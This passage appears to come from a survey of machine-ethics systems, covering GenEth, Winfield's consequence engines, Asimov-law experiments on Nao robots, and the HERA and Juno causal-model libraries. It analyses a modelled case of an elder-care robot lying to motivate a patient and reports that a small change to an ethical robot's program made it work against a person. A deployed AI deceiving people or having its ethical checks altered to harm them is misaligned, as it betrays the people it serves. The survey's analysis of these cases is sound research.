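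*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how the robot chooses an action. The robot first reduces its sensor data and other inputs to ten yes-or-no statements, such as "the battery is low" or "the patient has refused medication". A decision tree, a branching series of tests, then uses these statements to score each of the six actions on each of seven duties. Another program learned this tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. Finally, the robot uses the principle to compare the actions in pairs, sorts them and carries out the best one.

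*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives the scores for one situation. The table omits the three duties that score zero for every action.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good for the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
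| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. Adding up the scores would not have decided between charging, reminding and looking for a task, because each totals −1. The principle favours the commitment to give the reminder over both the robot's readiness and the good it might do by looking for a task.

### How the system explains a choice

With such a principle, the system can justify a choice by naming the condition that decided it and the training case behind that condition. For the vaccine refusal, it would explain that trying again does more to prevent harm and infringes on the patient's autonomy no more than the principle allows when a refusal is not fully autonomous. It could then cite the cancer patient in case 3, which produced this condition. A doctor who disagrees can point to an important difference between the two patients,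 which gives the ethicist a reason to revise the training cases.

Such an explanation begins only after the actions have their scores. Dennis and Slavkovik say GenEth can explain its decisions, but Liao and colleagues report that the version of the elder-care robot at that time could not explain why it took an action. Some of the knowledge behind its choices was only implicit, including the links between the robot's perceptions and the scores in the decision tree.

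To remedy this, they propose translating each decision into formal argumentation, a method for representing arguments and how they defeat one another. The translation treats the ethical consequences of an action as an assumption that other arguments can attack. An action is justified if its argument survives, and the defeated arguments show why the robot rejected the alternatives. The method also extends to the robot's beliefs about the world, so it can identify and handle inconsistent information.

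### The ethical Turing test

Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Anderson and Anderson adapted it into an "ethical Turing test", which measures how often a machine's choice in a dilemma matches an ethicist's.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with GenEth in 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Refusal of treatment, the dilemma from MedEthEx, produced the most disagreement. Anderson and Anderson think autonomous systems are unlikely to handle that subject because it is too ethically sensitive.

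The 88% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so their agreement was 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, where the principle was certain to give the answer the project had already chosen. Those questions measured whether outside ethicists shared the project's judgments. Only the remaining questions tested whether the learned principle worked on new cases.

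Anderson and Anderson thought they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might remove some misunderstandings, but it would also point the ethicists to the features GenEth uses. An ethicist who thinks the program has missed a feature would have less chance to show it.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that no test of this kind is sufficient for evaluating an autonomous system's ethics. They object to evaluating systems by imitation because a machine might pass by deception or despite inadequate reasoning. They consider verification a better standard, applied to a system whose behaviour is transparent by design and whose decisions rest on explicitly represented norms.

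GenEth already meets part of this demand, since anyone can read its principles. The objection still applies to the test, because two rules can agree on 28 questions and differ on the next. But verification would not show whether the principle itself is acceptable. The ethical Turing test is a modest attempt to validate the principle, and would be stronger if it used only new cases and outside ethicists.

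### Outside the training cases

The driving principle fails on a case outside its training. Suppose a person steps in front of the car, and the car can avoid them only by taking control and leaving its lane. Say swerving scores −1 for lane-keeping and +1 for preventing harm, while staying in the lane scores +1 and −1. Under the learned principle, the higher lane-keeping score is enough to make staying preferable to swerving, but the higher harm-prevention score is also enough to make swerving preferable to staying.

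Each action is therefore preferable to the other, so a program that sorted its options by this principle could choose either one, depending on the order in which it compared them. Anderson and Anderson intend a principle to order actions consistently, but the learning procedure checks it only against the examples it receives.

An ethicist who noticed this problem could enter the case, and GenEth would raise the bounds until the principle favoured swerving. The Andersons expect their principles to improve in this way, by moving back and forth between cases and rules, a method they take from the philosopher John Rawls. The method works only if somebody thinks of the missing case before the car encounters it, though GenEth's interface does suggest what type of case might refine the principle further.

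MedEthEx's rule has a similar gap. Under condition 2, an action that is one point worse on all three duties still counts as preferable. This does no harm in the original dilemma, where the duties never differ by exactly one point. Anderson and colleagues planned to try the same rule on other dilemmas involving the same duties, where such a difference might occur. They left the bounds loose because the program could assume an area of possible cases was safe until it met a negative example there. This assumption lets the program decide 18 cases from four examples, but it is hard to defend for a machine that acts without supervision.

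### Who supplies the judgments

Much of the moral reasoning goes into assigning the scores. MedEthEx combines how intense a harm is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects into a single number. Before the rule can apply, the health worker has to settle whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest question in the dilemma. Anderson and Anderson say that time and probability may belong in the components that work out the scores rather than in the principle. Those components would then have to determine, for example, whether a small chance of death counts as a serious violation.

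The choice of features is just as open, since Dennis and Fisher find no settled account of what makes a suitable ethical feature. They note that the elder-care robot treats "readiness", which mostly means battery charge, as a feature alongside the far more abstract "good".

The consensus behind the systems also comes from fewer people than the word suggests. For MedEthEx, the judgments came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist, whose views the team described as reflecting a general consensus. For the elder-care robot, the project's ethicist developed the duties and supplied the examples for the decision tree. Keeping machines out of controversial domains, as Susan Leigh Anderson advises, limits the risk. But one ethicist alone cannot discover where others disagree, and the questions on refusing treatment showed that outside ethicists did not always share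 the project's view.

Since 2020 the Andersons' project, whose website is called Machine Ethics, has also worked on incorporating public opinion into policy decisions by having the program learn principles from the public's judgments. This includes more people's views, but members of the public will often judge the same case differently, and no rule can be both complete and consistent if the same example is positive for some people and negative for others. GenEth avoids this problem by using only cases on which ethicists agree. With public judgments, somebody must either first reduce the answers to one verdict per case, perhaps by majority vote, or let the rule contradict some of them. Under a majority vote, a case that divides people 51 to 49 would shape the principle as much as one on which everyone agrees.

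## Systems that simulate consequences

Arkin's governor, Ethan and GenEth all rely on a description, supplied from outside, of what an action would do. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that predicts the effects of its own actions. Before the robot moves, a simulator tests each possible action in a model of the robot and its surroundings. The group calls this component a consequence engine.

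Simulating consequences suits moral theories that judge actions by their results, because a simulator can estimate those results. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a post on the robotics website Robohub, Winfield adds that it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duty or virtue.

### How the engine chooses an action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe an engine that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It starts from the current position and movement of the robot and of anyone nearby, then goes through the robot's possible next actions one at a time. For each action, it simulates what would happen to the robot and to the person and gives each of them a danger score. In their example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a probably fatal fall into a hole. Once the engine has scored every action,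 it applies a two-part rule:

- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that is safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, choose the action with the lowest danger score for the person.

Suppose a robot and a person are both approaching a deep hole, and the robot's own route passes it on the left.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
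| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot passes the hole and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

The person's score depends on what the robot does, so the second part of the rule applies. The robot leaves its route and goes ahead right, because that move gives the person the lowest score, 4.

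Adding the two scores for each action would lead to the same choice, since the totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10. But if a collision scored 6 for both the robot and the person, going right would total 12, and a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall. A robot following the rule would still choose the collision, because its own safety counts only when it cannot affect the person's. It would even accept its own destruction to reduce the person's score from 1 to 0.

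When several actions are equally good for the person, the rule allows all of them, even one that would destroy the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) fixed this in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, when they rewrote the engine for model checking. Their version first selects the actions that are best for people, then keeps only those that are best for the robot.

Their version also adds up the scores of everyone involved, so that the robot minimises total harm. Like any program that only adds up outcomes, it would push the bystander off the bridge to stop the runaway trolley.

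### Rescues by small wheeled robots

Winfield and his colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and a second robot, H, stood in for a person. The hole was virtual, a 60 cm square in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. A tracking system sent H's position and direction to A, which also had the hole's location. H could not detect the hole, but it automatically steered away from obstacles, so A could divert it by getting in its way.

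The engine ran twice a second and compared about 30 points that A could move to. Instead of the example's scores, the program used a weighted sum for each action. According to Dennis and colleagues, this sum combined how close A would come to its goal, whether A or another robot would be in danger, and how close A would come to the other robots. The team chose the weights so that danger to the proxy humans had the same priority as in the rule.

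In the first trial, A was alone and the direct route to its goal led through the hole. It went round the hole every time. In the second, H headed for the hole, and A left its route, diverted H and then continued to its goal. A succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs either trial included.

In the third trial, two proxy humans, H and H2, started at equal distances from the hole. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58% (about 19 runs) and both in 9% (about 3 runs). It rescued neither in about 14 runs, although it had never failed when only one was in danger.

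The engine did not favour either H or H2, so A tried to rescue both at once and often reached neither in time. Winfield (2014) calls this "dithering" in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*. The engine also chose again every half second with no memory of its last choice, so A could abandon a rescue it had begun.

A's successes in this trial were due to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected the danger to one of them first. A then went to help that robot and occasionally had time to help the other.

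The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a good reason not to let engineers decide whose life matters more. But a program could avoid that judgment by picking one person at random and sticking with the choice, and it would probably have rescued someone in many of the failed runs.

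Winfield calls the robot "minimally ethical." He does not claim that it is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept, but he thinks that even such a robot could be useful.

### Self-preservation, obedience and human safety

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the work to Nao robots in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. Simulation theory holds that people think by internally simulating actions and their effects. Vanderelst and Winfield put the simulator in a separate "ethical layer", which checks the actions the controller proposes before the robot carries them out.

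Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer with Asimov's three laws. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. They gave the laws no special moral status and used them because they explicitly cover how robots treat people.

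The arena had two marked places, one of which the experimenters designated as dangerous. A second Nao robot stood in for a person and could order the first aloud to go to either place. The first robot inferred the person's destination from the direction of their gaze. If the person was moving, the controller proposed both marked places and three points along the person's expected path, leaving out any that the robot could not reach before the person.

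For each proposal, the simulator moved the robot and the person in straight lines and stopped them if they came within half a metre of each other. It then calculated how safe each of them was from their final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 cm away and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the person's predicted safety is above 0.75, which means they are more than about 36 cm away, the layer scores the action by the robot's own safety and by whether it follows an order. Otherwise, it scores the action by the person's safety alone.

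The layer imposes the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that small measurement errors do not make the robot switch back and forth between actions. This margin would not help the robot choose between two people in equal danger, a case that Vanderelst and Winfield did not test.

They ran four experiments with the same program, changing only the destinations, the orders and the location of the danger.

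| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The robot's destination is dangerous, and the person stands still and gives no order | Went to the safe place instead |
| The same, but the person orders the robot to the dangerous place | Went to the dangerous place |
| The person walks towards the dangerous place | Intercepted the person, then went to its own destination |
| The same, but the person has ordered the robot to the safe place | Intercepted the person, then obeyed the order |

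In the third experiment, the robot came closer to the danger than the person did. The results therefore match the order of the laws, at least in a few simple situations. The plots for the first experiment, for example, show five trials.

The set-up also favoured the rescuer. The robot playing the person moved at no more than about 3 cm per second, while the rescuer moved at up to 8. The first robot always stopped when the two came within half a metre. A real person walks at more than a metre per second and could easily step round a robot 60 cm tall.

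### The same predictions can serve harmful ends

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with a version of the same architecture. In a simple game, one Nao robot helped another, which again stood in for a person, to win a reward. A small change to the program made the helper compete with the other robot or work against it.

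Vanderelst and Winfield were not surprised, since helpful and harmful behaviour require the same ability to predict people. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, about users or engineers who change a robot's ethical settings, and most of all about hackers. They consider encryption and similar protections feasible but unlikely to stop determined attackers. They conclude that the risk raises serious doubts about letting safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, make ethical decisions.

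A robot with no explicit ethics can be hacked too, but Vanderelst and Winfield reply that it would be much harder to turn into a weapon than an ethical robot, whose behaviour depends on a small number of rules that an attacker could change. Their concern is reasonable, but a robot without the ethical layer would still have most of the ability they worry about. A driverless car, for example, has to predict where pedestrians will go just to avoid hitting them.

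They argue that keeping the ethical component separate makes it easier to verify, but also easier for an attacker to find. If an attacker altered the component, a proof about the original would not cover the altered version.

### A layer that requests better options

In the 2017 experiments, the ordinary controller proposed the points where the robot could intercept someone. Dennis and Fisher point out that this controller must already have used ethical considerations, at least implicitly, to produce these options. Some of the ethics was therefore outside the layer meant to contain it.

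In 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, moved the job into the ethical layer. Their layer combines a simulator, a planner, a BDI agent that makes the decision and a recorder. About once a second, it goes through these steps:

1. The controller proposes tasks, which in the experiments were walking to one of two objects, A or B.
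2. The simulator predicts the result of each task. It measures how far the person and the robot would be from danger, how far the robot would be from its objective, how far it would walk and how long it would wait for the person at an interception point.
3. The BDI agent checks the person's distance from danger. If this is too small under every proposed task, the agent adds a belief that it needs new tasks, which triggers the planner.
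4. The planner suggests three points on the person's expected path. The first is the earliest point that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along at equal intervals. The simulator then evaluates these as well.
5. The agent compares all the tasks and sends the best one to be carried out.

Unlike the earlier engines, the agent never combines the measurements into a single score. It compares tasks first on the person's distance from danger, then on the robot's distance from an objective the person has ordered it to reach, and then on the robot's own distance from danger. These comparisons correspond to Asimov's three laws. Bremner and colleagues preferred this method because a model checker can handle it and people can follow it more easily than a weighted sum.

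Each comparison has a threshold, so that tiny differences do not decide between two acceptable tasks. Let v(s) be the person's distance from danger under task s, and let θ be the threshold. Task s is better than task t on this measure if

v(t) < θ and v(s) > v(t).

With a threshold of 1.5 m, tasks that leave the person 1.6 m and 2.5 m from danger are equally good, so the agent moves on to the second law. A task that leaves the person 1.4 m away is worse than both. The paper's formal definition reverses this comparison, but the explanation and the robot's behaviour fit the version given here.

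Bremner and colleagues added two rules for choosing between tasks that the three laws leave tied. If the person is far from danger, the robot selects the task with the longer wait at the interception point, which leaves more room for errors in the predicted times. If the person is close to danger, it selects the task with the shorter walk, because the robot might fall over on the way.

### Trials of the new layer

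Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on two Nao robots in five experiments and reported one representative trial of each experiment. The first two experiments repeated the earlier tests of self-preservation and obedience, with the same results.

In the third experiment, the person walked towards A, the dangerous object, while the robot's objective was B, the safe object. The robot could not stop the person by going to either object, so the agent triggered the planner and compared five tasks. Going to A, to B or to the furthest interception point would have let the person come too close to danger. Going to either of the two nearer interception points would have prevented this, and the robot chose the nearest because it kept the robot further from danger. After stopping the person, the robot went on to B.

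In the fourth experiment, the person ordered the robot to go to A while also walking there. The robot intercepted the person first and then obeyed, even though A was dangerous to the robot.

The fifth experiment repeated the rescue with the additional rules switched on. The robot chose the second interception point because it could wait there longer, and it met the person directly on their path. In the third experiment, errors in the predicted walking times had made it approach from the side. The interception in the fifth experiment was better, but it took place much closer to the danger.

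For this last experiment, Bremner and colleagues reduced the danger thresholds from 1.5 m to 1 m so that the additional rules would work in the small arena. They acknowledge that thresholds are part of the robot's ethics. A higher threshold for the robot's own safety, for example, would make it more likely to protect itself. In a real building, someone would have to justify these distances as carefully as the order of the laws.

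The recorder, which Bremner and colleagues call an ethical black box, works like an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores the robots' positions, the options and their measurements, and the agent's beliefs and rules at each step. An investigator can use it to reconstruct why the robot chose one interception point over another. The researchers also used model checking to show that the agent's choices respect the laws.

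The layer improves on Ethan, which requests new plans only after trying all the existing ones, but the layer's planner is much more limited. Bremner and colleagues designed it for this one scenario and accept that it does not generalise well. Every option is a place to walk to, so the robot cannot try a spoken warning, which would often be the simplest way to stop a person from walking into danger. The agent also requests new tasks only when a person is in physical danger. If none of the three suggestions is acceptable, it must still choose the least bad task.

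Asimov's laws have a more basic gap, since they give a robot no way to choose between two people when it can save only one. Dennis and Fisher later described them as a test code with obvious shortcomings. It was reasonable to test the architecture with familiar laws, but the trials are not evidence that a robot should follow them.

### Errors in prediction

All these robots used very simple models of people. The e-puck engine assumed that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed, which was only approximately true. The errors mattered little because the engine made a new prediction every half second, and they shrank as A came closer. Repeated planning also corrected for errors in the expected walking times in the Nao trials. Such correction works when everyone is moving at a few centimetres per second, but there is much less time for it when a child is running towards a road.

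A model can also be wrong about a person's intentions. Bremner and colleagues designed their robot on the assumption that a moving person is heading for an object in the arena and does not know which objects are dangerous. The robot would therefore try to stop an electrician who was deliberately walking towards a live cable. Ordering the robot to keep away would not help, because the first law, to protect people, overrides the second, to obey them.

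Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in artificial theory of mind*, accepts that the internal model "falls far short of a full artificial theory of mind", the ability to predict what others think and do. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (2024) extends the idea with a model that assigns people intentions towards objects the robot can see, turns these intentions into actions and simulates what might follow. This covers more than straight-line movement, but the robot still has to guess the intention correctly.

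The robots in the experiments also had information that a robot in a home would lack. An external tracking system located everyone, and the researchers specified in advance what was dangerous. The e-puck's model of the arena was fixed, so the robot could not have responded if the hole had moved.

### The cost of looking ahead

The e-puck's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of events in each half-second cycle. Each simulation covered the next 10 seconds, so the simulator could test about 30 actions per cycle. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have halved that number, and a more detailed simulator running at a tenth of the speed would have allowed only three. Even the simple simulator had to run on a separate laptop because the robot's own computer was not powerful enough. *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* reports of later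 experiments that predicting the future "clearly incurs a computational overhead".

Designers therefore have to trade the accuracy of each prediction against the number of actions the system can evaluate. The e-puck engine covered only a grid of points around the hole and the goal, and the Nao robots evaluated at most five destinations. Both shortcuts leave out possible actions, which may include the best one.

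### Values that movement does not reveal

Simulating movement helps little with autonomy, and Dennis and Fisher expect privacy to be difficult too. They think a simulation of how information spreads might be enough to identify privacy risks on social media, but probably not within a small group such as a family and its health workers. For example, a robot may commit a serious breach of trust by telling a patient's son something about the patient's health that it could harmlessly tell a nurse.

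A robot may sometimes have to ask people what they want before it can judge whether to intervene. In Dennis and Fisher's example, a home-support robot would first check that a smoker knows the risks and, if so, would let them smoke at home.

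## HERA and Juno: judging actions with causal models

HERA is a Python library whose users describe what causes what in each situation, so it can keep track of whether a harm helped bring about the good result or was only a side effect. Winfield's consequence engines don't record this, so they cannot apply the principle of double effect.

HERA includes several moral theories because its designers did not want to pick a single right one. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) suggest that more people may accept an action if several theories permit it. When the theories disagree, a robot could pause and ask a person what to do.

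### What a model contains

HERA's description of a situation is called a causal agency model. It contains:

- the actions the agent can take
- background facts, such as whether there is a fire (a later addition)
- the possible consequences
- a mechanism for each consequence, which states when it occurs
- utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each action or consequence is
- the consequences that the agent intends by each action

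Actions, background facts and consequences are all either true or false. A mechanism has the form "consequence := condition", as in

people_can_see := daylight or lights_on

Once the user has chosen an action and set the background facts, the program works out which consequences follow. It starts with those that depend only on actions and background facts, then repeatedly adds those that depend on consequences it has already worked out. This works only if the mechanisms never make a consequence depend on itself, even indirectly.

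The program also uses but-for causation to determine what caused what. A variable x is a but-for cause of a variable y if both are true and y would have been false had x been false. To test this, the program sets x to false, ignores the mechanism that normally determines x, and recalculates everything that depends on x. For example, the lights are a but-for cause of people being able to see at night, but not in daylight, when people could see without them.

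### Three verdicts on one lie

In one of the examples from 2017, an elder-care robot has to get an unmotivated man, Mr Smith, to exercise and eat well. The robot tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, but it works. The model has four mechanisms:

false_belief := lie
motivated := false_belief
exercises := motivated
healthy := exercises

The false belief has a utility of −1, being healthy 5, and being unhealthy −5. The robot intends only for Mr Smith to be healthy.

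Lying totals 5 − 1 = 4 and not lying totals −5, so under utilitarianism the robot may lie and may not refrain.

Double effect has five conditions. In HERA's version, an action is permissible if:

1. the action itself has a utility of at least 0
2. no intended consequence has a negative utility
3. at least one intended consequence has a positive utility
4. no consequence with a negative utility is a but-for cause of one with a positive utility
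5. the utilities of the consequences that the action causes add up to more than 0

The lie meets every condition except the fourth. If Mr Smith had not believed the lie, he would not have exercised and would not be healthy, so the false belief is a bad means to a good end. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself could instead give the action a utility of −1, and the lie would then fail the first condition.

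HERA reports which conditions an action violates, and the team's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, turns this report into a spoken explanation. For example, the robot can tell someone that they are not allowed to lie because lying would use a bad means.

The third theory is Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. To apply it, Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added a list of the people who matter in the situation, a record of whether each action or consequence affects them well or badly, and a set of goals for each action. A person is an end of an action if at least one goal affects them well and none affects them badly. A person is a means if the action leads to something that affects them and is a but-for cause of a goal. An action is permissible if everyone who is a means is also an end.

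Lindner and Bentzen's definitions would permit the lie to Mr Smith, though they do not discuss his case. His false belief makes him a means to the robot's goal, but that goal is his own good health, so he is also an end. The same rule forbids a borrower from falsely promising to repay a loan, because the lender gains nothing from the borrower's goal. HERA's version of Kant therefore forbids lies that exploit people but not lies told for their own good. Kant himself condemned lying far more broadly. Lindner and Bentzen say they aim to contribute to machine ethics, not to interpret Kant correctly.

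### Flowers, trolleys and a drowning woman

HERA's Kantian rule can forbid an action that harms nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Utilitarianism and double effect both permit this, since everyone is better off. The Kantian rule forbids it because Alice is a means to Celia's happiness and not one of Bob's ends. If Bob's goals also include Alice's happiness, the rule permits the gift. Lindner and Bentzen accept that the rule is demanding, since it would permit a taxi ride only if the passenger's goals included the driver's earnings.

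The rule can also be more lenient than double effect. It permits a man to have his leg amputated to save his life, because his survival is the goal. Double effect, strictly applied, forbids the amputation because the harm is the means of saving him.

Bob's action and its effect on Alice are the same in both versions of the flower example, and only the list of goals differs. Such a difference in motive may matter in a person, but a robot's goals are whatever its programmers enter. The programmers could make an action permissible by adding a goal that has no effect on what the robot does.

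Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter reading, under which an action uses a person as a means if any of its direct consequences affects them. The two readings differ on the runaway trolley. Under the first, a bystander may turn the trolley onto the side track, because the death of the one person there does nothing to save the other five. Under the stricter reading, the bystander may not, because that death is a direct consequence of the action and the action's goal does not benefit the person who dies. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the modeller.

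Neither reading requires anyone to help. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks past, he hasn't used her as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add that an agent should choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Even with this addition, they could not reproduce Kant's view that people have a duty to develop their talents.

### Problems with but-for causes

The but-for test gives odd results when a harm would have happened anyway. In another of the 2017 examples, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this because that person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them overboard is not a but-for cause of their death.

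Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge the general problem. If someone shoots a man who is already dying of poison, the shot is not a but-for cause of his death either. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has developed more sophisticated definitions of causation, but HERA uses the simpler but-for definition.

The verdict on the boat would be the same even if the man could have survived the sinking. In the model, the other three people live because the boat stays afloat, and it stays afloat because the crew threw him overboard. If the program sets his death to false but leaves him in the sea, the others still live, so his death is not the means of saving them. The total is also positive (3 − 1 = 2). For double effect to forbid the action, the modeller would have to treat throwing him overboard as bad in itself, separately from his death.

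HERA also has a Pareto principle, which forbids an action only if an alternative is no worse in any respect and better in at least one. It permits both options in the trolley and lying cases, because each option avoids a harm that the other doesn't. In the boat case it forbids doing nothing, since the heaviest man dies either way. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study, co-authored by two of them, in which people found dilemmas difficult exactly when the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed.

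### When the robot is unsure what is good

A HERA robot can also represent uncertainty about utilities by using several models with different utilities and giving each a probability. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd case in which a robot must either kill three people or bake them a cake, with no information about whether deaths or cakes are good. It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination of deaths being good or bad and cakes being good or bad. When it observes someone praising or condemning something, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that people praise good things and condemn bad things 80% of the time.

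After the robot sees someone praise a cake, it is 80% confident that baking is permissible under the principle of double effect. Its confidence under utilitarianism stays at 50%, because killing might still be better than baking. Once the robot has also seen someone condemn a death, its confidence under utilitarianism rises to 80%.

*Felix Lindner Publications* summarises a pilot study in which Lindner and Hanna Stellmach examined how people judge a robot that admits such doubts. Eighty people watched a video of a robot explaining its decision in a moral dilemma. The results suggested that those who did not already know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same action when it expressed uncertainty.

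A robot that learns the utilities still lacks the rest of the causal model. Nallur's survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), describes HERA as more flexible than other attempts because it can represent several philosophical approaches at once. But people have to build its causal models, and the agent cannot revise them when it encounters new information or a new environment. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation and hope that robots will eventually acquire such models from observation or conversation.

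### The smart home that would not evacuate

Even a small model can lead to a verdict that its builders did not expect. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that controls the lights and can try to evacuate the residents. There is a fire, and it is dark. The designers wanted the system to turn on the lights and evacuate the house, but under double effect it would not. A simplified version of their model has these mechanisms:

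lights_on := turn_lights_on
people_can_see := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
danger_in_house := fire
people_are_safe := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house

Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses resources, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that they are on, and that of the evacuation attempt is that people leave.

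Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the fourth condition. Without the lights, people could not see, would not leave and would not be safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety, and their negative utility makes them a bad means. The condition rules out a means with a utility of −1 even when the benefit is 10, just as it rules out saving a life through the loss of a leg.

The simplified model seems to have two further faults that Dennis and Fisher do not mention. It lists only two utilities. If the others are all 0, turning on the lights and evacuating also fails the second condition, because the system intends the lights to be on, which has negative utility. It fails the third as well, because people leaving the house has a utility of 0, so no intended consequence is positive. With these utilities, the system could not evacuate the house even in daylight.

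The 2021 paper on Juno, the system in which the team built this example, suggests that these two faults come from the simplified version. Dennis and colleagues do not include a model for double effect there, but they describe a similar smart home. They assign the −1 to electricity consumption instead of the lights. Leaving the house during a fire has a utility of 0, as assumed above, but the system's goal is safety, which is worth 50.

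The Juno team could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further effect of the lights being on. The model would then include

resources_used := lights_on

with a utility of −1 for resources_used and 0 for lights_on. The table tests turning on the lights and evacuating at night in the simplified model, then with this repair, and finally with people's safety as an intended consequence too.

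| Condition | Simplified model | With the repair | With safety also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions not bad in themselves | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | Fail: lights_on is −1 | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Something good intended | Fail: neither intended consequence is positive | Fail: both are 0 | Pass: people_are_safe is 10 |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Fail: lights_on leads to people_are_safe | Pass: resources_used leads to nothing else | Pass |
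| 5. Total above 0 | Pass: 10 − 1 = 9 | Pass: 9 | Pass: 9 |

The repair is reasonable if the −1 stands for, say, the electricity bill or the emissions from generating the power, which come after the lights are on. It is less convincing if the −1 stands for the electricity itself, because a lamp has to draw current before it can shine.

The same change could also excuse real wrongs. Suppose a modeller gives Mr Smith's false belief a utility of 0 and adds a further consequence, "the robot has betrayed his trust", with a utility of −1. The betrayal does not help make him healthy, so the principle of double effect would now permit the lie. Someone therefore has to judge whether a harm really is a side effect, and HERA cannot check that judgment.

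Dennis and Fisher also print a different fifth condition from the 2017 paper's. Theirs adds up the utilities of all consequences that hold, including those the action did not cause. Suppose the fire will destroy the house whatever the system does, and the modeller gives this a utility of −20. The total for evacuating is then 10 − 1 − 20 = −11, so the condition rules out saving the residents. The 2017 version leaves out the loss of the house because the evacuation does not cause it.

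Dennis and Fisher see the example as a reason not to rely on stakeholders' approval of a model, because many people would have missed the problem.

### Juno: changing the model with the context

Juno re-implements HERA as a BDI agent, which lets researchers model check the whole program. It also addresses the practical problem that the right utilities often depend on the circumstances. For example, people need to see in the evening, but not when they are asleep.

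The agent repeats a cycle of six steps:

1. It takes in facts from its surroundings and drops those it no longer observes.
2. It infers further beliefs from these facts.
3. It returns to its default ethical model and applies the changes for every context that currently holds.
4. It builds a HERA model and selects one of the actions that HERA finds permissible. If there are none, it selects "do nothing".
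5. It carries out the selected action.
6. It removes beliefs that the action has made out of date, such as an obligation that it has now met.

The fourth step makes a mistaken veto dangerous. If the principle of double effect ruled out every action in the burning house, an agent with this cycle would do nothing.

Each context rule is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard, φ, is a logical formula that is true when the agent is in the context, and f is an update to the ethical model. An update can change utilities or how something affects people. It can also add goals and facts but not remove them, so designers have to keep the default model minimal.

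In a simple example, a system decides whether to switch off a light that somebody has left on. Having the light off is always worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night. In the evening, switching off the light totals 1 − 10 = −9, so the system leaves it on. At night the total is 1, so the system switches it off. The system also switches the light off during the day, because people can see without it.

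Several contexts can hold at once, so Dennis and colleagues require their rules to be consistent, meaning that two rules whose guards can be true together must not give the same item different values. Suppose a night rule makes waking the residents worth −1 and a fire rule makes it worth 5. A fire can break out at night, so the rules conflict. The designer would have to restrict the night rule to nights without a fire, and in a larger system would have to check every pair of contexts for such overlaps. Dennis and colleagues leave conflicting contexts to future work.

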